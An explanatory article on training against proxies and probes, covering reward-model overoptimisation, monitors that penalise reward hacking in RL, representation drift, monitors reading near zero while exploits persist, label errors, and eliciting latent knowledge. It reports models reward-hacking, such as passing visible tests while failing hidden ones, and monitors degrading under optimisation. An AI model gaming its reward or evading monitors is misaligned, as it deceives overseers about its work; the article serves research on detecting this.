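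Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, accepts the objection for ordinary language models but not for every design. People feel distress when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to the content of beliefs. In his account, this doesn't corrupt the beliefs because the reward changes what a person wants, while a separate process updates what the person believes. Training a language model changes both together, including the activations that a probe reads. Byrnes concedes that in his design, a plan that happens to avoid the detector still earns reward and becomes more likely. The frozen copy in *Features as Rewards* creates a similar separation more simply, but it has the same weakness.

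A narrower rule would let the developer train on one measure if they hold out another whose errors are unrelated to the first one's errors. This seems the most defensible position, but it makes step 3 essential, because two probes with different names may measure the same thing. The published experiments so far mostly concern toxicity, harmful instructions and factual claims, where somebody can read the output and check it. The objection is strongest for deception that leaves no trace in the output, because the held-out probes would then be the main evidence and would be hard to test.

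### Sealed probes with flawed labels

Keeping a probe out of the model's training doesn't correct the labels the probe learned from. Suppose an automatic grader marks an answer as correct whenever the model endorses it. If the developer uses this grader's labels for all three kinds of probe, each will learn to detect endorsement, however carefully the developer separates the data.

This example uses invented numbers and starts from the 1,000 answers in the opening section. Training then makes the model endorse 150 wrong answers that it had rejected.

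| Invented figures | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and endorsed | 680 | 680 |
| Correct and rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong and endorsed | 30 | 180 |
| Wrong and rejected | 270 | 120 |
| Answers that the probes label correct | 71% | 86% |
| Answers that are correct | 70% | 70% |
| AUROC against the grader's labels | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUROC against the truth | 0.94 | 0.69 |

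The training probe, held-out probe and retrained probe all show a 15-point improvement and agree perfectly with the grader, but the model hasn't become any more accurate.

Real experiments have this weakness to different degrees. In Wehner and Fritz's study, RoBERTa labelled the examples for every probe and also measured the final toxicity rate. Prasad and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for both labelling and evaluation. The September study separated the two more, since it trained its harmfulness probes on annotators' labels and used a separate language model to grade the results.

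The developer should therefore label the held-out probe's training data using a different source, such as a calculator or people checking original documents, and include conflict cases in that data. The developer should also check the trained model's outputs against such a source. In the invented example, if people check 100 random answers that the probes label correct, they should find about 4 errors before training and about 21 afterwards.

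## Track the gap between proxy and ground truth during optimisation

Comparing the proxy with ground truth at intervals during optimisation can show when the two diverge. Labels collected only before and after training can show that they diverged, but not when. The timing matters because a run can improve a model for a while and then make it worse, and the developer wants to keep the version from just before it starts getting worse.

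The obvious warning sign is a growing gap between the two scores. Unfortunately, the gap grows even when everything is going well.

### Why the gap grows under selection

Suppose each output has a true quality V, and the proxy score is U = V + X, where the error X is independent of V. Let V and X both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If we know only their sum, nothing distinguishes V from X, so both have the same expected value. Those two values must add up to the score, which gives

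E[V | U = u] = u / 2

An output that scores 4 therefore has an expected true quality of 2, and the other 2 is luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a more general formula, which for means of zero becomes

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(X)]

If the error had three times the variance of the truth, only a quarter of any score would be real.

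Best-of-n selection picks the output with the highest proxy score U. The standard deviation of U is √2, and the highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the winning proxy score averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. The expected true score is half of that, about 1.77. For the best of 10,000, the proxy score averages about 5.45 and the true score about 2.72.

The gap has grown from 1.77 to 2.72, but the selected output has also improved by almost a full standard deviation. A developer who stopped because the gap grew would have missed that improvement and gained nothing in return.

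A gap can also be large from the start and still be harmless. If the proxy overrates every output by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so best-of-n picks the same output as it would with a perfect proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this case to show that an imperfect proxy doesn't have to cause a decline.

### When more selection does harm

Whether the truth keeps rising depends on how often very large errors occur. Normally distributed errors become rare very quickly as they get larger. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so enormous errors are unusual but still occur in a large enough sample. When a normally distributed truth and a heavy-tailed error add up to an enormous score, most of that score almost always comes from the error.

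*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers selecting outputs that score above a threshold on a proxy whose error is independent of the true value. It proves that if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the expected true value of the selected outputs returns to the average without selection as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

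An invented example shows both this and a worse case. It uses the normal model above, except that one output in 10,000 triggers a fault in the grader, which adds a random amount between 100 and 100,000 to the score. If the pool contains any faulty scores, the output with the largest fault wins. The chance that a pool of n outputs contains no faulty scores is 0.9999ⁿ. In the fourth column of the table, faults affect outputs at random, so a winner with a faulty score has an average quality of 0. In the last column, faults affect bad outputs, whose average quality is −3.

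| Outputs to choose from | Proxy, normal error only | Truth, normal error only | Truth, faults on random outputs | Truth, faults on bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.76 | 1.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.07 | 1.79 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 1.00 | −0.89 |
| 100,000 | 6.21 | 3.11 | 0.00 | −3.00 |

A trial with 100 outputs would reveal almost nothing, since the faults cost at most 0.05 there.

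Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

The strong form is plausible for real proxies because their errors are rarely independent of quality. For example, Gao and colleagues note that if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where extra length makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) does not assume it.

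For a correctness probe, each answer is either right or wrong. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats this case as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Picking the higher-scoring of two answers improves accuracy on average whenever the proxy's AUROC is above 0.5. With many answers, only the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and wrong answers matter.

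Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, with means μ_c and μ_w for correct and wrong answers and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls towards zero. The turn comes at roughly

n* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ]

This is the point where the best wrong answer scores as high as the best correct one, so it only approximates the optimum.

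In an invented example, correct answers have a mean proxy score of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0. If the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the AUROC is 0.87 and n* is about 3,000. If their standard deviation is 2, the AUROC is 0.81 and n* is about 7. A developer who compared the two proxies only by AUROC would see a modest difference and miss that the second fails hundreds of times sooner.

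### The curves from 2022

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this rise and fall in language models. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. A reward model is a network trained to score responses by how much people would prefer them. To create the proxies, they trained smaller reward models on the large model's preferences. They then optimised a language model against each proxy.

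To measure how far optimisation had moved the model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(y) log[ P(y) / P₀(y) ]

Here P₀(y) is the probability of response y before optimisation, P(y) is its probability afterwards, and the sum covers all responses. The divergence is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. The distance is the square root of the divergence, d = √KL.

For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Its square root, the distance d, is 1.9 for n = 100 and 2.9 for n = 10,000, so taking a hundred times as many samples increases d by only about 1.

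The true reward, measured from its starting value, followed a different curve for each method:

- **Best-of-n:** R(d) = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α is the early benefit per unit of distance and β is how fast that benefit declines. Setting the slope to zero shows that the ground-truth score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the score returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n would peak at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 samples.

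The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n for the same gain in proxy score, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the ground-truth score as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

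Their "ground truth" was a model, so the curves measure the gap between a proxy and the model that produced its labels. They don't measure any gap between those labels and what people want.

### What later work has changed

The same pattern appeared in newer training methods. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, using GPT-4o mini to mark each response against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's responses on a separate medical benchmark. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much, so the researchers used it only for these checks.

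The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The reward on the training questions showed no sign of this decline, averaging 98% late in the medical run.

Yang and colleagues don't interpret the size of the gap, because one judge may be stricter than the other. A fixed difference in strictness would shift a curve up or down, but it couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. A judge whose errors change as the model changes could produce that divergence, so they also examine which criteria the training judge over-credits.

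To counter this, they left out a random selection of criteria at each step. On the science questions, this reduced the fall from 21.5 points to between 16.4 and 18.0, so most of it remained.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of proxy training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one in which the highest attainable true reward grows with √(log M) and the KL divergence that the proxy can safely support grows with log M, where M is the number of training comparisons. They tested proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth.

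This growth is slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The excellent fit is weaker evidence for the exact formula than it seems, because log M fitted almost as well as √(log M) for the smallest proxy (R² of 0.990, compared with 0.992). Aouad and colleagues chose among existing responses or reweighted them and never trained a model against the proxies, so the rule still needs testing on reinforcement learning.

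A limit on KL does not guarantee that the gap between proxy and ground truth stays small. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed, some models can have an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original model. Such a model only needs to produce outputs with enormous scores very occasionally. The two reward models they tested looked light-tailed on ordinary text, so heavy tails are a risk to check for, not a known fault of current proxies.

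Other work suggests that the 2022 curves are one of several possible patterns. In Yano and colleagues' analysis, accuracy can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall steadily, or fall and then recover. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that over-optimisation comes mainly from the proxy's errors on high-scoring outputs, so two proxies with the same overall accuracy can lead to very different amounts of over-optimisation.

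### Monitors with random errors

A monitor that penalises bad behaviour during training is a proxy too, and its accuracy beforehand is a poor guide to how it will hold up. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this on Qwen3-4B. Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task. They built three environments with known flaws:

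- a coding task in which a program can earn full marks without solving the problem
- a medical chat in which the model gets partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis
- a biography task in which adding false details can raise the total score

Every experiment used ten random seeds. In the coding environment, training penalised outputs flagged by a probe or by a larger language model acting as judge, but most runs still ended in reward hacking.

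They then simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher initial accuracy at both suppressing hacking and preserving performance. Random errors have no pattern for the model to learn, so the simulated monitors keep their initial accuracy.

A 90% accurate monitor can be enough to discourage hacking because an honest attempt then earns more on average than a hack. A correct program earns 3.5, and the penalty is 3, so a hack earns an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. An honest attempt always earns 0.5 for code that compiles, succeeds about 35% of the time, and is wrongly penalised 10% of the time, so it earns an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. Hacking earns more once accuracy drops below about 83%. This includes 70%, so matching the real monitors at that accuracy mostly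 shows how badly the real ones did.

The real monitors became less accurate as training went on. Over three of the runs, the judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training dropped by 30–34% on the same outputs, so switching to a new judge is no substitute for collecting new labels. In the biography environment, a probe that had caught 68% of the bad cases in its training data caught only about 30% of those that emerged during the run.

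Changes to the monitors, such as lower thresholds, easier training problems and a stronger judge, reduced hacking in the medical chat to the level of a model trained without the flaw. In the biography task, the improved judge cut hacking by 86 percentage points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. These results come from one small model and from flaws the researchers knew about in advance.

### Representation drift

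When a probe's score changes during training, either the model is writing different text or the same text now produces different activations. Wong and colleagues separate the two with a measure called *representation drift*. They run the trained model and the original model on the same outputs and compare the probe's scores:

drift = average of [ s(trained model's activations) − s(original model's activations) ]

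The probe scores outputs from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more suspicious outputs. A drift of −0.24 means that the same text scores 0.24 lower when the probe is applied to the trained model.

| Probe used as a penalty in the coding environment | Drift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on data from other settings | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 |
| Trained on outputs from three earlier runs, used on repeats of those runs | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
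| The same probe, used on seven new runs | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 |

The third row is surprising because the probe did suppress hacking in the new runs. A developer who looked only at behaviour would have missed that the probe was becoming unreliable. When the researchers dropped flagged outputs from training instead of penalising them, they found no drift, but some models still learned to hack.

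In the runs with a probe penalty, hacking was also already common by the time drift appeared. Drift is worth measuring because it shows whether the probe still reads activations as it used to, but it can't show whether the model behaves well.

### When the monitor score is close to zero

In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write short programs. They showed the model one test in the prompt and kept others hidden. They counted a program as an exploit if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

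They trained against three monitors, with three seeds each. Two of the monitors estimate how early in its reasoning the model has settled on its final answer, one by checking five points in the reasoning and the other by checking one. The third is a probe. All three had passed the same test beforehand, with AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.78.

| Monitor used in training | Monitor score at the end | Exploit rate in each run |
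|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98% |
| Early commitment, five points | Median of 0 | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| Early commitment, one point | Median of 0 | 93%, 13%, 9% |
| Probe | About 0.000000001 | 95%, 97%, 96% |

With the early-commitment monitors, runs with a median score of zero had exploit rates from 9% to 94%, although runs with the same monitor differed only in their random seed. The average score was no better a guide, since the worst run with the single-point monitor had the lowest average of the three. Only the hidden tests distinguished the runs. Three seeds are enough to show that a low score can occur with either a low or a high exploit rate, but far too few to show how often each occurs or which monitor is better.

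The probe failed because Zhou and Tao had validated it at the end of the program, but during training it read a token after an added question and answer about whether the response was truthful. Its score at that position was practically zero from the first recorded step, so those runs had almost no monitoring. A quick check of the spread of scores before training would have caught this.

### A monitoring plan

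1. **Put both scores on a common scale.** Using labelled answers from the original model, fit a curve that converts the proxy score into the probability that an answer is correct, then freeze it. The average probability is now directly comparable with the share of answers that people find correct. Refitting the curve during training would make the gap disappear from the chart without fixing anything. Store the raw scores as well. Zhou and Tao's logs kept only standardised penalties, so they couldn't reconstruct how the early-commitment scores had changed during training.
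2. **Test the readout exactly where training will use it,** at the same layer, token position and prompt format.
3. **Choose the checkpoints and a fixed set of prompts.** Keep these prompts out of training, and save the model at every checkpoint. If Yang and colleagues had graded only the final model, they would have missed the peak. For best-of-n, the checkpoints are values of n, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.
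4. **Label current outputs at every checkpoint.** Labels from before training describe answers that the model may no longer give. Held-out probes can score outputs between checkpoints and prompt an earlier check.
5. **Oversample high scores and reweight,** as in an audit by score band.
6. **Report a confidence interval for every estimate.**
7. **Fix the stopping rule before training starts.** Otherwise it is too easy to explain away a bad checkpoint while the proxy is still climbing.

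For steps 5 and 6, let W be the share of all answers that fall in a band, p the share of checked answers in that band that are correct, and m the number checked. Then

estimated share correct = Σ W × p

standard error = √[ Σ W² × p(1 − p) / m ]

and the 95% interval is about two standard errors either side.

The stopping rule has to account for repeated checks. If each of ten independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. The developer should therefore divide the acceptable risk of a false alarm among all the planned checks.

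The people running the optimisation also need to decide whether to continue until there is clear evidence of harm, or to stop unless there is clear evidence of improvement. The first rule will let some damage through while the evidence builds up. The second will end some good runs early, which is probably the better mistake if the model will do anything dangerous.

Yano and colleagues propose a rule for best-of-n that needs no labels. It fits two overlapping bell curves to the proxy scores, treats the higher-scoring curve as correct answers and the lower-scoring one as wrong answers, and estimates n* from them. This assumes that the proxy tracks correctness, which the developer is still trying to establish. If the proxy tracks endorsement instead, the higher-scoring curve will consist of endorsed answers, and the rule will estimate the best n for finding those.

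### One run through the plan

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer trains a model with a correctness probe as the reward and plans checkpoints at steps 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400. At each checkpoint, the model answers the same 10,000 prompts. People check 200 answers chosen at random from the top-scoring 5%, and 400 from the other 95%.

The developer writes down two reasons to stop:

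- The share of correct answers overall is clearly lower than at any earlier checkpoint.
- The share of correct answers in the top 5% is clearly lower than at the start.

With five checkpoints, the first condition involves ten pairwise comparisons and the second involves four. Dividing a 5% risk of a false alarm equally among these 14 comparisons leaves about 0.36% for each, so "clearly" means by more than 2.7 standard errors of the difference. If either condition is met, the developer stops training and returns to the last checkpoint that passed.

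| Step | Proxy: average probability correct | Correct in the top 5% | Correct in the rest | Correct overall, reweighted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 95% | 69% | 70% | 0 |
| 100 | 77% | 94% | 74% | 75% | 2 |
| 200 | 83% | 90% | 77% | 78% | 5 |
| 300 | 88% | 75% | 76% | 76% | 12 |
| 400 | 92% | 62% | 69% | 69% | 23 |

Each overall figure has a margin of error of about ±4 points. At step 0, people find 466 of the 600 checked answers correct, or 78%. Without reweighting, this is 8 points too high because a third of the checks come from the best-scoring 5% of answers.

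At step 200 the gap has reached 5 points, but overall accuracy is still rising. Accuracy in the top band has fallen from 95% to 90%, a drop of 1.9 standard errors, so training continues.

At step 300, overall accuracy has dropped by less than 2 points, which is well within the margin of error and would not be a reason to stop. But accuracy in the top band has fallen 20 points since the start, or 5.8 standard errors. This meets the second condition, so the developer stops the run and goes back to step 200.

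The last row shows that if the run had continued to step 400, the overall decline would have been large enough to meet the first condition, and the model would have been slightly less accurate than before training. A simple random sample of 600 answers at each checkpoint would have included only about 30 from the top band, so the 20-point fall would have been 2.3 standard errors, too little to stop the run at step 300.

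The developer can also find out why the proxy rose. At step 300, the probe averages 0.88 on the trained model's activations and 0.85 when the original model reads the same answers. Drift therefore accounts for 0.03 of the 0.18 rise since the start, and changes in the text account for the other 0.15. Accuracy rose by only about 0.06, so more than half of the rise due to text comes from answers that the original probe overrates. Running the reward probe on a frozen copy would have removed the drift, but most of the problem would have remained.

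## Find out which side is wrong

A disagreement between a readout and human labels doesn't show which is wrong. The developer in the previous section's example assumed the raters were right whenever the probe accepted an answer they had marked wrong. That assumption is safe for 14 × 14, but on a page about contract law, a rater may have missed a clause, or the written definition of "correct" may not settle the case.

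There are four possible causes, and each has its own test.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad labels | Relabel with better-informed raters | They reverse the label | Relabel |
| A vague or badly stated concept | Ask raters for their reasons | They give different labels for reasons that the others accept | Restate the concept |
| A faulty readout | Refit it on more varied data | The new readout follows the labels on fresh conflict cases | Repair the readout |
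| A different concept in the model | Intervene on the activations | The model's behaviour follows a rival concept | Stop using the readout as a target |

The developer should check the labels and the definition first, because the other two tests, refitting and intervention, rely on them. Those two tests also need more than one disputed answer, so the developer has to collect a few hundred similar ones.

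### Relabel and ask for reasons

The new raters should have whatever the old ones lacked, such as the original documents, a calculator or training in the subject. They shouldn't see the old label or the readout's score. Mixing in some undisputed answers keeps them from guessing which ones are disputed.

Raters who agree can still be wrong. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task on which pretrained models do far better than people. Five annotators labelled it with perfect consistency, but only about 60% of their test labels were right. A method that used the model's own judgement and no human labels reached 80%. With 100 test examples, the human figure has a margin of about ±10 points, so the difference is probably real. A developer who took the annotators' agreement as proof of accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the model was at fault.

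Raters' reasons help separate careless labels from real disagreement. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), raters decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. They labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained every label, giving 1,933 explanations. They then judged whether each explanation made its label valid, with four judgements per explanation. A label is an error if its reason is invalid, and different labels for the same pair are real disagreement if each has a valid reason.

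Suppose two raters reject "196" as the area of a room that measures 14 metres by 14 metres. One wrote that 14 × 14 is 186, and withdraws the label after rereading that explanation. The other wrote that an area needs a unit, and the raters who accepted "196" agree that this is a fair reading of the instructions. Relabelling fixes the arithmetic mistake, but the second disagreement calls for a clearer definition that says whether a correct answer must include a unit.

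Language models can do some of this work. GPT-4 was the best automatic system for finding errors in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' data, though it did worse than people. *EVADE* (2025) studies whether language models can validate explanations they generated. A model could pick out suspicious labels, but people should recheck them and make the final decision, especially if the model is the one being tested.

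A definition can also be clear and still specify the wrong thing. To show the limits of its method, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a dataset in which the preferred poems are those that mention the word "sun". The instructions were only to pick the better poem. The method failed, as expected, because nothing in the instructions or in a model's idea of a good poem suggests that mentioning the sun matters. Retraining a probe wouldn't help there, because the definition itself has to be rewritten to state what people want.

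### When a majority label creates a false mismatch

Most datasets reduce several raters' answers to one majority label, which hides real disagreement. Suppose 60% of all suitable raters would accept a particular answer. The probability that at least two out of three raters accept it is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 0.65

so about 35% of the time the majority label contradicts the view that most raters hold. If a tenth of the test set splits this way, a readout that always matches the wider majority will still show a mismatch rate of 3.5%. There is nothing to repair, and another panel of three would produce a different list of "errors".

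Hiring more raters makes the majority label more stable, but when raters split 60/40, using that label still counts the 40% as mistaken. Comparing the readout with the share of raters who chose each label, as in the tests of word meaning, avoids this. A readout that gives the majority label a probability of 0.6 may accurately match human opinion.

The choice of raters affects the labels too. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that, of four raters, one used "neutral" most often and another used "contradiction" most often. If one of them labels most of the legal answers and the other labels most of the maths answers, a difference between the raters will look like a difference between the subjects. All raters should therefore label a shared set of answers, and label some answers twice. A rater who often contradicts their own earlier labels is probably careless or confused,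 but one who consistently differs from the others may be applying a different rule.

If the reasons show that the definition is vague, the developer should rewrite it and have new raters apply it to new cases. If the new raters still disagree, the disputed cases may have to stay outside the concept, and the developer shouldn't reward the readout on them.

### Refit the readout on more varied data

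After confirming that the labels are correct, the developer can fit a new probe on data that includes conflict cases and test it on other conflict cases. If its predictions match the labels, the old probe was at fault, as in Jayabahu's ally and opponent game.

The new probe should be trained on the same number of examples as the old one. Otherwise, any improvement may come from the extra data instead of the extra variety.

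The developer should also fit one probe to all the conditions together instead of refitting it for each. Jayabahu gave the same model 14 system prompts and fitted a new probe to the ally trials under each one. The AUROCs on opponent trials ran from 0.080 to 1.000, but most of that variation came from the refitting, since a single frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials. A developer who saw only the refitted probes' scores might conclude that some prompts made the model suppress the truth.

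A refit can fail because the developer probed the wrong layer. When the model had to infer the secret bit, even the probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16. The developer should try several layers and at least one non-linear probe before concluding that the concept is missing.

As with held-out probes, the angle between two probes is weaker evidence than their scores. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) studied role-played historical beliefs and found an endorsement signal almost at right angles to its truth probe. This suggests a model can represent endorsement and truth separately, but the paper warns that its truth probe may track coherence or likelihood.

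### Intervene on the activations

A probe can accurately read a concept that the model doesn't use. To find out what the model uses, the developer changes the activations and observes how the output changes. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) calls such interventions an important validity check on probes.

For a linear probe with weights w, the simplest intervention pushes the activations x along the probe's direction:

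x′ = x + α × w / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w, and α sets the size of the push. The probe's score at that layer rises by α‖w‖ whatever the model does, so the evidence must come from the model's behaviour, such as whether it now withdraws its answer. A push of the same size in a random direction serves as a control, because any large enough change can disrupt a model.

Two other methods use activations that the model has actually produced:

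- **Activation patching** copies activations from one run of the model into another, as *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025) explains. The developer could copy them from an answer the model rejects into one it endorses, and then ask whether the answer is right.
- **Quantile setting** raises the units that respond to one concept to their 99th percentile and lowers those for a competing concept to their 1st. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses this method and checks both the probe and the output afterwards.

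An intervention can show that the model uses a direction, but not which concept the direction represents. Pushing down a true representation of correctness should make the model doubt its answer, but so should pushing down a representation of endorsement. The developer therefore needs to use conflict cases to find a separate direction for each concept first, then compare how much each direction affects behaviour. Lu lists interventions along such directions as future work, so it remains open whether the models in that study act on the endorsement signal that the probes detected.

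If behaviour follows the correctness direction, the old readout was the only problem. If correctness is readable but behaviour follows endorsement, a repaired probe can still monitor the model, but the model itself needs more training. The second case is plausible because *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that, in two model families, encoding a concept and generating an answer rely on causally separate circuits.

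A failed intervention is weak evidence by itself. In models that handle both images and text, *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found that changing a concept's representation could redirect answers, but the effect depended on which directions the researchers changed and how.

### When people cannot judge the answer

All four tests require someone who can recognise a correct answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers what happens when nobody can.

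"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The footage would look fine, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the swap or the tampering.

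The developers therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple scenes that people fully understand. At least two reporters would get every training question right:

- The **direct translator** converts what the predictor represents into human terms. It reports the theft.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions. It reports that the diamond is safe.

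"A person would judge this correct" is thus a rival concept for "this is correct", and people can't reliably label the cases where the two concepts disagree, because those are the cases they get wrong. Mistakes in the training labels also favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them and the direct translator doesn't.

### The proposed remedies

Some remedies are meant to produce better labels. A person could operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then label what really happened. This defeats a reporter that imitates the watcher, but not one that reasons as well as possible from everything people know. Such a reporter could, for example, check all 100 software faults that the operator might have exploited, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands.

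AI assistants could then teach people the missing physics. But training a network may produce that knowledge with far fewer resources than science needs, in which case human knowledge would stay behind what the predictor has learned, given any realistic amount of resources. People could instead adopt whichever model of the world makes the best predictions. Christiano and colleagues object that the best model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", so people who used it couldn't answer the original question.

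Another group of remedies accepts that both reporters fit the labels and adds a penalty that should favour the direct translator.

| Penalise reporters that | Why this might work | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Are complex | A translator needs only a dictionary, while a simulator needs a whole model of a person | A very large predictor needs a very large dictionary, but the model of a person stays the same size |
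| Take a long time to compute | A translator can reuse the predictor's work | The training questions may be easy enough for a simulator to answer quickly |
| Read the last stages of the prediction | A simulator needs the finished footage | If a thief disables the camera first, what people will believe is settled before the theft |
| Work with many different predictors | A translator fits only one predictor, while a simulator needs only its footage | A simulator can memorise a simply described predictor and give nonsense with any other |
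| Give inconsistent answers across scenes | A simulator might report tampering only in scenes where people could notice it | A simulator can learn to pass the consistency checks too |

Christiano and colleagues reject a remedy as soon as they find one plausible case that defeats it, so their counterexamples don't show that any of these remedies would fail in practice. They consider their arguments against the penalties on computation time and inconsistency far from conclusive. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a solution exists for the worst case.

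*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally proves part of the argument. An "evaluation simulator" is a system that gives whatever answer the evaluator would mark as true. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that the system can learn, every sufficiently capable system becomes an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make them elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. For example, an engineer might label every program in the training set correctly but miss subtle bugs in harder programs.

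The title is stronger than the result for perfect feedback, which is only that training *may* go wrong, with no probability given. That result covers strategies that evaluate a system only by its behaviour and have no preference between equally capable systems. It might not apply to a strategy that examines the model's internals or has a reason to favour honest models. The proof also assumes that people and the AI divide the world into the same variables, so it doesn't cover the "diamond" problem. The theorem about mistakes is already useful because it gives developers a reason to worry more about systematic labelling errors than random ones.

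A more recent proposal, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), conditions the model on the quality of the oversight during training, then asks it for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model generalizing to an evaluator better than any it was trained with. Christiano and colleagues worried about this same generalization from easy cases to hard ones.

### Experiments that withhold a known truth

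Researchers can study the problem safely by choosing questions with known answers and hiding those answers from the training method. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that in early experiments, linear probes recovered the right answers from "quirky" models even when the models' outputs were wrong.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) made the test harder in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They applied two kinds of method to Llama 3.1 models. Some methods used no labels, including the search for consistent answers that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. Others learned from labels on a much easier task, such as deciding which of two numbers is larger.

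One experiment tested how accurately the methods could tell a right solution to a maths problem from a wrong one. Adding a line in which a character agreed with one of the two solutions, picked at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the methods find whatever is most salient to the model.

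The methods failed more clearly on political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was true, every method except one kind of probe ensemble followed the statement's political leaning more closely than its truth.

Rare failures were also hard to detect. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, only a probe trained on the easier task exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 at spotting malicious ones. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion one. When the researchers mixed maths with political opinions, which have no right answer, the methods' confidence was about as high on the opinions as on the maths. Combining methods helped only partly.

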